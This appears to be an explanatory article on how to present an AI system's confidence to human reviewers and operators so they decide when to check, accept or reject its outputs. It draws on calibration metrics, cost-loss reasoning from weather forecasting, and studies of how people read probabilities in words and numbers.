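# Presenting AI uncertainty to human overseers so that they decide correctly

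## What is an AI's uncertainty, and when is an oversight decision correct?

Presenting AI uncertainty means telling an AI system's overseers how likely a particular output is to be wrong. An overseer may be a reviewer, who judges the system's outputs after they are produced, or an operator, who supervises the system while it acts and approves or refuses its next step. Neither has time to check everything, and an AI saves little work if every output needs a full check. The subject draws on machine learning for ways to estimate uncertainty, on psychology for how people interpret the estimates, and on meteorology, where forecasters worked on the same problem much earlier.

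In code review, for example, an AI agent proposes a change to a program and a reviewer decides what to do with it. She can accept the change as it stands, check it by reading it closely and running tests, or reject it and write the code herself. If the agent is still working, she can also stop it. Most changes are fine, and the few bad ones rarely look bad. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o wrote a function with one wrong token, a ">=" on the third line. A programmer normally sees only the code. The paper proposes marking each line and token with its likelihood of being right, so that the programmer looks at the third line first.

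An AI system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. Whether this helps the reviewer depends on how the system produced the number and on what she stands to lose.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers with access to these probabilities can combine them into a score for the whole answer, but the score depends heavily on how they are combined. For example, a model might write a code change of 100 tokens, giving 99 of them a probability of 0.99 and one, the comparison operator, a probability of 0.30. Multiplying all the probabilities gives 0.11, but a product shrinks as the text gets longer, whether or not anything is wrong. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its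 Uncertainty?* (2025) instead uses the geometric mean, which corrects for length. Here the geometric and arithmetic means are both 0.98, while the lowest single probability is 0.30. The same change could therefore be scored at 98% or 30%, and only the lower score would lead an overseer to check the operator.

For code, the lowest token probability seems to be the better score. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five such scores on 14 open models, now several generations old, which repaired bugs, patched security holes and answered reviewers' comments. The lowest token probability did best overall. They reasoned that most tokens in a code change are trivial, but one wrong token can break the whole change. However, a low token probability may only mean that there were several good ways to write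 the line.

A developer can estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and measuring how often the answers agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), if the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, the confidence is 0.6. Answers should be grouped by meaning rather than exact wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. This is harder with code. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that two different database queries can return the same result, while identical calls to an outside service can return different results if something changes between them. Sampling ten times also takes about ten times as much computation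 as answering once. Even full agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because a model can make the same mistake in every sample.

A model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the stated percentages tend to be too high, partly because of how developers train the models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct.

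Earlier work cited in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* found that agreement among samples was often more accurate than stated confidence, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence does worse for agents that work through many steps. The survey's own experiments, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

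These raw scores don't necessarily match the AI's probability of being right. Developers can convert a score into such a probability by fitting a curve to past cases with known outcomes. The usual technique, Platt scaling, uses logistic regression to estimate that probability from the raw score. Explaining one way it can fail requires two more definitions.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system's confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. With Y = 1 for a right answer and c for the confidence, this means that Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the system uses. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can have perfect calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse.

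Suppose two models each propose 100 code changes, and 70 of each model's changes are correct. Model A gives every change a confidence of 70%. Model B gives 90% to half of its changes, of which 45 are correct, and 50% to the other half, of which 25 are correct. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only Model B's confidence scores help a reviewer decide which changes to check. If she has time to check 50, Model A's scores give her no reason to pick one change over another, so on average she finds 15 of the 30 faulty changes. With Model B, she checks the 50 changes marked 50% and finds 25.

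A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B scores 0.74.

The code-revision experiments of Lin and colleagues produced cases like Model A by accident. They applied Platt scaling to the average token probability, which was often so uninformative about success that the fitted curve gave every change the same confidence, equal to the overall success rate. This happened with 5 of the 14 models on bug repair and with 11 of the 14 on security patches, judged by whether the patch passed its checks. The remaining scores often fell into only two or three probability intervals, yet some of them had very low calibration error. A developer who looked only at calibration error might have picked one of these.

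That error is usually the expected calibration error. Researchers compute it by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The number of bins affects the result and can change which method has the lowest error.

The Brier score is a better single number, because it responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

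BS = (1/n) × Σ (c − Y)²

A lower score is better. Suppose a model estimates the chance that each of three changes is right. The first gets 90% and is right, which contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The second gets 70% and is right, which contributes 0.09. The third gets 80% and is wrong, which contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is 0.74 / 3, or about 0.25, and most of it comes from the one confident mistake. The score is also "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual probability estimate.

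Over the full hundred changes, Model A scores 0.21 and Model B 0.17. As the survey by Lin and colleagues recounts, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score equals a base-rate term, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones. With 70% of changes right, the base-rate term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. The penalty is zero for both. The reward is zero for Model A and 0.04 for Model B, whose two groups each lie 20 percentage points from the overall average (0.2² = 0.04).

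### When to check

A better score does not by itself tell the reviewer what to do. For that she needs to know what a check costs and what a missed fault costs. Meteorologists have a simple model for the purpose, the cost-loss model, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain for weather. A user can take precautions at a cost C, whatever the weather then does. If she takes none and the bad weather comes, she loses L. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, sets out the same four outcomes with their usual names. Carried over to code review, they look like this:

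| | The change is faulty | The change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks | C (hit) | C (false alarm) |
| Reviewer accepts unread | L (miss) | 0 (correct rejection) |

Let p be the probability that the change is faulty, which is one minus the confidence if the confidence is calibrated. Checking costs C either way. Accepting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so pL on average. Checking is cheaper when pL > C, that is, when

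p > C / L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, the probability of a fault above which the overseer should check. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and a missed fault wastes 200 minutes of other people's time. The threshold is 20/200, or 10%. If the AI is 85% confident in a change, the change has a 15% chance of being faulty. Accepting it unchecked loses 0.15 × 200 = 30 minutes on average, more than the 20 minutes a check takes, so the overseer should check. If a missed fault wastes only 100 minutes, the threshold rises to 20%, the expected loss falls to 15 minutes, and the overseer should accept the change without checking. The correct decision differs between the two cases even though the AI's confidence is the same, so no single level of confidence is high enough in general. A display that colours everything above 80% green in effect applies a 20% threshold, regardless of how long a check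 takes or how much time a missed fault would waste.

Real checks miss some faults, which the simple version ignores. If a check catches a share d of faults, it prevents an average loss of only d × L on each faulty change, and the threshold becomes C / (dL). With d = 0.6 in the first example, the threshold is 20/120, or about 17%, so the change at 85% confidence is no longer worth checking. A reviewer who is bad at finding faults should therefore check less often, which is a reason to improve the checks.

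The reviewer can work out when to reject in the same way. Suppose that fixing a fault takes 50 minutes whenever it is found, in addition to any other loss, and that writing the change by hand takes 60. Checking then takes 20 + 50p minutes on average and rejecting takes 60, so rejecting without checking is better once p exceeds 80%. The reviewer accepts the change when p is below 10%, checks it from 10% to 80%, and rejects it above 80%.

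Whether to stop an agent mid-run depends on more than the chance of failure. Two runs may be equally likely to go wrong, but one can still recover, say by retrying a failed call, while the other is about to delete something permanently. The survey by Lin and colleagues adopts a quantity from earlier work called intervention advantage, the gain from intervening now rather than letting the run continue. This is the right quantity for the decision, but researchers do not yet have standard ways to estimate it.

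The reasoning so far assumes that the stated confidence is accurate. Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020), at the European weather centre ECMWF, say the best action depends on comparing C/L with how often the event is expected to happen when a given probability is forecast, not with the forecast probability itself. If changes marked 95% turn out right only 80% of the time, the chance of error is 20% rather than 5%. That is above the 10% threshold, so she should check.

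### What a correct decision is worth

Palmer and Richardson begin their article with a quotation from Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three qualities that people conflate when they praise a forecast: whether it matches what the forecaster really thinks, whether it matches what then happens, and whether it helps anyone decide better. The Brier score measures how well forecasts match events, but an overseer needs forecasts that lead to better decisions.

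Palmer and Richardson measure those on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero is what the user could achieve from the base rate alone, by always taking precautions or never taking them, whichever is cheaper. One is what she could achieve with a perfect forecast. Model B makes a good test. Its hundred changes contain 30 faults, a check costs 20 minutes and finds any fault, and only the cost of a missed fault varies:

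| Loss from a missed fault | Threshold | Cost using the base rate only | Cost using Model B's confidence | Cost with perfect knowledge | Value of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 40% | 1,500 | 1,250 | 600 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 50% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |

With a threshold of 20%, the reviewer spends 1,000 minutes checking the 50 doubtful changes and loses another 500 to the five faults she lets through among the others. That saves her a quarter of the time. With a threshold of 10% or lower, she has no reason to skip any change, even those marked 90%, and with a threshold of 50% or higher, she has no reason to check even the doubtful ones. The confidence is equally well calibrated and discriminates equally well in every row, but it has value only when it changes what she does in some cases. Palmer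 and Richardson show the same thing in forecasts of summer rain over Europe in 2014. ECMWF's single best-guess forecast had no value beyond climate averages for users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios, while its probability forecast helped a much wider range of users.

An oversight decision is correct, then, if it has the lowest expected loss given what the overseer could know at the time, even if it turns out badly. Suppose a reviewer checks every change that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Given 100 changes at 85% confidence, she will check them all and find nothing in about 85. She will have spent 2,000 minutes to avoid a loss of 3,000 minutes, and each check that found nothing was still the right decision. A manager who sees only those checks may well conclude that they were mistakes. A fair test of a way to present uncertainty therefore has to add up checking time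 and losses over many cases.

Minimising expected loss may even be the wrong goal where one bad month could ruin somebody. Stephenson considered 30 forecasts of a hazard that occurs one time in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 1/10, which he describes as typical for users of weather warnings. The average total loss was lowest when the system gave a false alarm on 8% of uneventful days, but the risk of a very large total loss was lowest when it did so on 23%. An overseer who fears a rare disaster more than regular small losses should therefore accept more false alarms than the cost-loss ratio alone would justify.

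### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Experiments with human overseers usually measure whether people follow the AI when they should, which is simpler than measuring the consequences of their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. People can trust a system without following it, or follow one they distrust, as they do under time pressure. Ratings of trust or satisfaction therefore cannot show that oversight has improved. Direct evidence is limited, as Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies since 2018 that met their criteria for measuring appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices.

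How often people follow the AI is not enough to judge their decisions either, because the same rate of agreement can produce very different accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, take an AI that is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it 70% of the time. The final decisions are 100% correct if she overrides only the AI's wrong answers, and 40% correct if she overrides only right ones. If she cannot tell which are which and overrides at random, she keeps 49 of the 70 right answers in every hundred and corrects 9 of the 30 wrong ones. That makes 58% of the final decisions correct, compared with 70% if she had always followed the AI.

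Human oversight can thus make decisions worse, and the more accurate the AI is, the fewer answers a person can override before her accuracy must fall below the AI's own. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI is 90% accurate, a person who follows less than 80% of its answers will be less accurate than the AI alone, however well she chooses which ones to override. She needs a way to find the 10% of answers that are wrong, and one candidate is a confidence measure that discriminates between right and wrong answers.

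Complementarity, the hoped-for result, means that a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word for a weaker condition, that the pair beats the AI alone, and some reported successes meet only the weaker one. Accuracy also counts every error equally. For the reviewer in the first example, accepting a faulty change is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary check, so a display that raised her accuracy by making her accept more changes could still leave her worse off.

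### Why compare it with weather forecasting

Weather services issue forecasts every day, soon find out whether they were right, and have decades of research on how people interpret them. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (National Research Council, 2006) observes that people who get a single number make their own informal estimates of how wrong it might be. Before the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota, the outlooks gave two river levels and no margin of error, and residents generally did not realise that the water could go much higher. The river crested well above both levels, but within the error one would expect of such a forecast.

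An AI's stated confidence differs from a weather forecast in two ways. A forecaster predicts something external, but the AI is assessing its own answer, so whatever made the answer wrong may also have made the confidence wrong. Outcomes are also harder to observe. A forecaster soon learns whether it rained, but a fault in accepted code can go unnoticed for years, and until someone finds it, the change is recorded as a success.

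## When an AI says it is 80% confident, 80% of what?

The phrase "80% confident" doesn't specify which set of cases the 80% is a proportion of. That set is called the reference class. An overseer who assumes a different reference class from the one the developers intended can apply the cost-loss model correctly and still make the wrong decision. Most of the evidence on this mistake comes from rain forecasts. American media have given the chance of rain as a percentage since 1965, and researchers have studied how people interpret that percentage for almost as long.

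### What people think a 30% chance of rain means

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). People picked the most and the least appropriate of three readings: it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time tomorrow, or in 30% of the region. They then explained the forecast in their own words.

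Meteorologists who forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow mean that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's. On the other two readings, it will certainly rain tomorrow, and the 30% is the share of the day or of the region that gets rain.

| City | People asked | Rain percentages in the mass media | Most popular reading | Share choosing "days like tomorrow" |
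|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | since 1965 | days | about two-thirds |
| Amsterdam | 117 | since 1975 | time | a fifth to a third |
| Berlin | 219 | since the late 1980s | time | a fifth to a third |
| Milan | 203 | only on the internet | time | a fifth to a third |
| Athens | 108 | none | time | a fifth to a third |

In all four European cities, people most often picked the meteorologists' reading as the least appropriate. In the free answers, several people in New York and Berlin thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

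Familiarity explains little of this. Forecasts in Amsterdam had given the chance of rain as a percentage for 27 years and forecasts in Athens never had, yet the correct reading did not get a majority in either city. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives chose it slightly more often (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations could add to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website described a 10–30% chance as both "almost none" and "almost nowhere", which confuses how likely rain is with how widely it will fall.

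Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, had earlier found a different confusion among 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Officially, a 30% chance of rain meant a 30% chance at any one point, such as your house. Only 39% chose that meaning, while 56% thought it meant a 30% chance of rain *somewhere* in the forecast area. Hardly anyone thought it meant rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. Most people understood the number itself, and 90% picked the right meaning of an 80% forecast. Using words instead of numbers didn't help, as only 28% knew that "precipitation is likely today" referred to a single point.

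How many people misunderstand a forecast depends partly on how researchers ask. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2018) describes an American survey that asked the same people two differently worded questions about one forecast. 29% chose the correct reading on the first question and 19% on the second, but only 7% got both right. Juanchich and Sirota suspected that people avoid the correct answer because "days like tomorrow" is hard to picture, so they replaced it with an option about the share of tomorrow's forecasts that predict rain. The new option reflects how forecasters run many simulations and count how many produce rain. Of those who chose one of the listed readings, 67% chose the correct one, compared with 53% in an earlier sample that saw the old wording.

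Some of that gain may not be real. In a pilot study, 29% of people thought the new option referred to a share of forecasters, a known misreading that the main study did not offer as a separate choice. Answers to a second question give firmer grounds for optimism, because 73% of people recognised that it might not rain at all.

### What helps, and whether it changes decisions

In *Probability of Precipitation*, Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols (2009) looked for a forecast that people would misread less often. They ran three experiments with more than 450 students in the rainy Pacific Northwest. According to the University of Washington, where they did the research, they asked students in the first experiment how much of the time and over how much of the area it would rain. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and 43% gave it both times. In the third experiment,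 52% understood this, and students made significantly fewer errors when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain, which makes it harder to believe that rain is certain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed a more explicit forecast, which would state that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it rains, and that it will rain "in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction". They did not test this wording. According to Juanchich and Sirota, earlier attempts to clarify the reference class improved understanding slightly, if at all.

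It is less clear that misreading a forecast leads to bad decisions. The students who misread it were more likely to say they would take an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket, as you would expect if they thought rain was certain. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who chose the days reading, 54% for the time reading and 51% for the region reading. These differences are small, and they concern what people say they would do when little is at stake. They also don't show that correcting someone's reading would improve their choice.

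### Four readings of an AI's confidence

An overseer who sees "80% confident" beside an answer can misread it, much as people can misread an 80% chance of rain as rain in 80% of the region. The figure is meant to mean that 80% of the answers given at that figure are right, but she might think that 80% of *this* answer is right. She would then be certain that the answer contains a fault and wonder only where it is. Faced with a 50-line code change, she would expect about ten bad lines and look for them, although four in five such changes have nothing wrong with them.

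The overseer might also read the figure as a rating of the system's general competence. She would probably drop this idea if she saw the figure change from one answer to the next, but some systems give nearly every answer the same confidence, so she would have no reason to drop it.

The fourth reading, that eight out of ten experts agree, is wrong for a rain forecast but sometimes close to right for an AI. When developers estimate confidence by sampling an AI's answer repeatedly, the reference class is the set of samples. Eight matching answers out of ten do not mean an 80% chance of being right until developers have calibrated that figure.

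The confusion that Murphy and colleagues found, between rain at your house and rain somewhere in the area, may matter more as AI agents take on longer tasks. If an agent writes ten functions, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 95% is correct for each function, but a reviewer who relies on it to approve the whole change accepts about a 40% chance of a fault while believing the chance is 5%. If her rule is to check any change with more than a 10% chance of a fault, she will skip a check she should have made.

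These parallels are inferences from the weather surveys, which do not show how often overseers misread an AI in each way. A display could still rule out most of the misreadings just by stating the reference class: "Of the last 1,000 changes given this confidence, 800 passed every test." This wording also makes clear that "right" meant passing the tests, which is a weaker standard than having no faults.

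### Calibrated overall, wrong for the unusual cases

An overseer who reads the figure as intended can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it got 765 of the 900 routine cases right (85%) and only 35 of the 100 unusual ones (35%).

A reviewer who receives a random mixture of cases will find about one answer in five wrong, as she expected. If she receives only the unusual cases, perhaps because her team specialises in them, 65 answers in a hundred will be wrong. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and finds any fault, and a missed fault wastes 60 minutes. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of error is above 33%, which is her action threshold. Because she believes the chance is 20%, she accepts all hundred answers unchecked and loses 65 × 60 = 3,900 minutes,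 when checking them all would have taken 2,000. A colleague who handles only routine cases, where the chance of error is 15%, is right to accept the answers unchecked.

The second reviewer needs calibration within subgroups, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of right answers among unusual cases as well as overall. The system would then state 85% confidence in the routine answers and 35% in the unusual ones. The average confidence would still be 80%, but the Brier score would improve from 0.16 to about 0.14.

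The American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* draws a similar distinction between climatological probability, which is how often it has rained at a given place and time of year, and conditional probability, which is how often it has rained there under particular conditions, such as an El Niño year. A farmer who uses the climatological figure to plan for an El Niño year is in much the same position as the reviewer with the unusual cases.

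Dividing the cases into ever smaller groups does not solve the problem, because small groups give unstable estimates. If only ten of the unusual answers had known outcomes, the share that were right could easily be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Each answer also belongs to many groups at once. The same code change might belong to three groups with different success rates: Python changes (85% right), changes to payment code (60% right) and changes to files that nobody has touched in years (35% right). No calculation can determine which of these is the correct reference class. A reasonable rule is to use the narrowest group that has enough known outcomes and to tell the overseer which group it was.

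It matters that the overseer is told which answers the 80% refers to, because she may know something about the case that the system did not use. For example, she may know that she receives only the unusual answers. If the display states that the 80% refers to all answers at that confidence, she has a reason to doubt that it applies to the ones she receives, which she would not have if the display showed only "80%".

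### Does it help to give a frequency instead of a percentage?

A frequency makes it harder to leave out the reference class, since "eight out of ten" prompts people to ask "ten what?" Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many of them thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He began telling them instead that three to five of every ten patients who took it had such problems, and they seemed less anxious. But he had switched to a frequency and named the reference class at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped.

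*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviews 327 studies and reports no consistent advantage for frequencies over percentages. In one of the studies, people made fewer errors with frequencies, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the reference class. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from naming the class, which can also be done with a percentage. The review also cites Juanchich and Sirota's experiment as evidence that specifying the class improves understanding, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because it changed the answer options and left the forecast the same.

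Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared the two formats for an AI's confidence. Fifty people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer judged 15 images of skin lesions, three of which showed cancer. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. Cao and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays:

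| What people saw with the AI's answer | Were they likelier to switch to it when the AI was more confident? | How often they switched to it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | no | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw confidence, too high at 88% on average | no | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated confidence, 80% on average | no | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated confidence as a frequency | yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

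People paid attention to the AI's confidence only when they saw it as a frequency. Even then, they were no better at resisting wrong advice (the differences in the last column are well within chance), and they did not report understanding the AI's confidence better than people who saw percentages. But when they and the AI had made the same mistake, seeing the AI agree lowered their confidence in their answer by 2.5 points on average, whereas it raised confidence by 13 points among people who saw no AI confidence.

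The frequency display changed the numbers as well as the format. If a calibrated system gives 72% confidence that a lesion is benign, then 72 of every 100 lesions with that score are benign. The display said that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign, a figure that comes from applying the 72% a second time. By the same rule, 95% confidence would become 95 and 90, and 60% would become 60 and 36. The gap between a confident answer and a doubtful one therefore looked wider to this group, which might by itself explain why only they responded to it. The display also referred to "samples like this", which meant lesions with a similar score, but a layperson would naturally take it to mean lesions that look alike. The study had only about a dozen people per display, so the result needs repeating.

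The experiment does not show that any display improved decisions, because Cao and colleagues compared the displays on four measures that did not include the accuracy of people's final answers. Across all four groups, people were right 53% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and 67% afterwards, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which giving an AI's confidence as a frequency brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate.

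On this evidence, clarifying the reference class can improve understanding somewhat, and stating an AI's confidence as a frequency may make people more responsive to it, but the experiments haven't shown that either leads to better decisions. They may have missed the main benefit, because none of them put people in the position of a reviewer who receives only unusual cases, where knowing the reference class should help most.

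### Chance and missing knowledge

More recent experiments have accompanied the figure with an explanation of where the uncertainty comes from. An AI asked whether a fair coin will land heads should give 50%, and nothing it could learn beforehand would improve on that. It might also give 50% when asked whether an obscure software library contains a certain function, but only because it has seen too little of the library. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the outcome, while uncertainty about the library is epistemic, meaning it comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and can be reduced with more training examples.

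The boundary depends on what information the AI has. House prices vary partly because of features missing from the data, such as the view. The AI cannot distinguish this variation from chance, but some of it would become predictable if developers added the view to the data.

The difference ought to matter to an overseer, because it affects whether a check is worth making. She can settle the question about the library by reading its documentation, but she can't find out how the coin will land by reading. A check may catch nearly every fault that comes from a gap in the AI's knowledge, if she can fill the gap, but it catches almost none that come from pure chance. The fewer faults a check catches, the higher her action threshold, so when faults come from pure chance the threshold rises above 100% and she should never check.

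To find out whether people treat the two kinds differently, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, ran two experiments on house prices, each with 80 Americans. In the first, people estimated a price, saw a range from a simulated AI, and revised their estimate. Half had learned that the width of the range came from variation in the data, and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone had passed a test on what this meant. Holstein and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the range:

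reliance = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (middle of the AI's range − first estimate)

Someone who first said $200,000, saw a range centred on $300,000 and settled on $250,000 would score 0.5.

People relied on the AI less when its range was wider, but the explanation made no significant difference. In the second experiment, one group saw only the range and the other also saw a rating of each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance did not differ significantly between the groups (0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them). Among people who saw the ratings, reliance fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, and the two kinds had similar effects. However, an exploratory analysis found that people who saw the ratings more often rejected the advice outright when uncertainty was high.

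Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference between the two kinds of uncertainty, in an experiment where 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Explaining either kind reduced reliance on the AI compared with not mentioning uncertainty, but people relied on it least when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data. This may be the wrong way round. If costs vary by chance, that chance affects a person's own guess too, so she gains little by preferring it to the AI's. She is more likely to have an advantage when the AI lacks knowledge that she has. People were also modestly more satisfied with the system when they saw either explanation, but this is not evidence that they decided better.

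Holstein and colleagues did not test whether people's decisions improved, and in their first experiment the explanation could hardly have helped. They set the AI's error at three-quarters of the stated uncertainty whichever explanation people received, so people had no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. In real systems, a model given unfamiliar inputs may also incorrectly estimate how much of its uncertainty is due to chance.

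The participants could also use the explanation only to revise a number. A code reviewer has more options. If the agent has rarely seen the library, she can open the documentation or ask a colleague who uses it. If the change fails only when two users happen to click at the same moment, she is unlikely to learn when that will happen by rereading the code, and she might do better to limit the harm from the failure.

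## Should uncertainty be given in words or in numbers?

A verbal probability is a word or phrase that stands for a degree of probability, such as "likely". It gives neither a percentage nor a reference class. Language models often express doubt this way, in phrases like "this should probably work", and many people prefer it. But an overseer has to turn the phrase into a rough number before she can compare it with her action threshold, the chance of error above which a check is worthwhile.

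### How differently people read the same word

Several literature reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that each person interprets probability words fairly consistently, but that interpretations differ widely between people. One person might take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. Other studies dispute the consistency, because the same reader can interpret a word differently in different contexts. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that even weather forecasters trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases vary in their interpretations when the context changes.

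Some organisations have tried to fix the meanings with an official scale. US intelligence agencies use one with seven steps, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses another. The two scales define the same words differently:

| Phrase | US intelligence agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | below 33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | above 66% |
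| Very likely | 80–95% | above 90% |

Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. As Wintle and colleagues recount, the average answer in one of these studies was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", although two-thirds of participants had access to the official definitions. This shift toward the middle is called regression toward 50%.

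This regression towards the middle may be partly due to the panel's scale. Its ranges overlap, so "likely" covers everything above 66%, including a 95% chance, which most readers would expect to be called "very likely". Harris and colleagues found less regression when the definition read "66–100%" instead of ">66%". In Wintle and colleagues' own experiment, which used the American scale, people on average took "likely" to mean 73% and "unlikely" to mean 29%, and their estimates moved towards the middle only for the most extreme phrases.

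Overseers' tendency to read extreme phrases as less extreme than intended still matters, because an AI that is usually right will often use such phrases. If it calls a code change "almost certainly" correct to express a probability of 97%, a reviewer who reads the phrase as 90% will believe the chance of a fault is 10% instead of 3%. If she checks only changes with more than a 5% chance of a fault, she will check changes that she should accept.

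### Does it help to print the number beside the word?

Wintle and colleagues gave 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One said that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, people gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors meant. They saw the probability phrase alone, with a link to the official scale, with a pop-up definition, or followed by its range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

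Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how far the person's range overlapped the official one. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% scored 53% against the official 5–20%, because the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together. Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this penalises precision. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% has understood the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin rescored the data by the share of the reader's range that fell inside the official one.

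| What people saw | Overlap, original score | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's score | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Word with a link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Word with a pop-up definition | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The brackets helped by far the most on both measures. The link and the pop-up helped little because about half the people never used them, and those who opened the link did so for only two of the eight sentences on average. A reviewer working through a queue of code changes is unlikely to use them more.

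The result for brackets is less impressive than it looks, because the sentence included the answer and people only had to copy it. Even so, 18% of their best estimates fell outside the range they had just read. Some people may have been giving their own view of Afghanistan instead of the one in the sentence.

### Words that point in a direction

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead to different decisions. "There is a chance that the fix works" draws attention to reasons it might work, while "it is doubtful that the fix works" draws attention to reasons it might not. Psychologists call this directionality. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had given the two phrases the same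 numerical probability.

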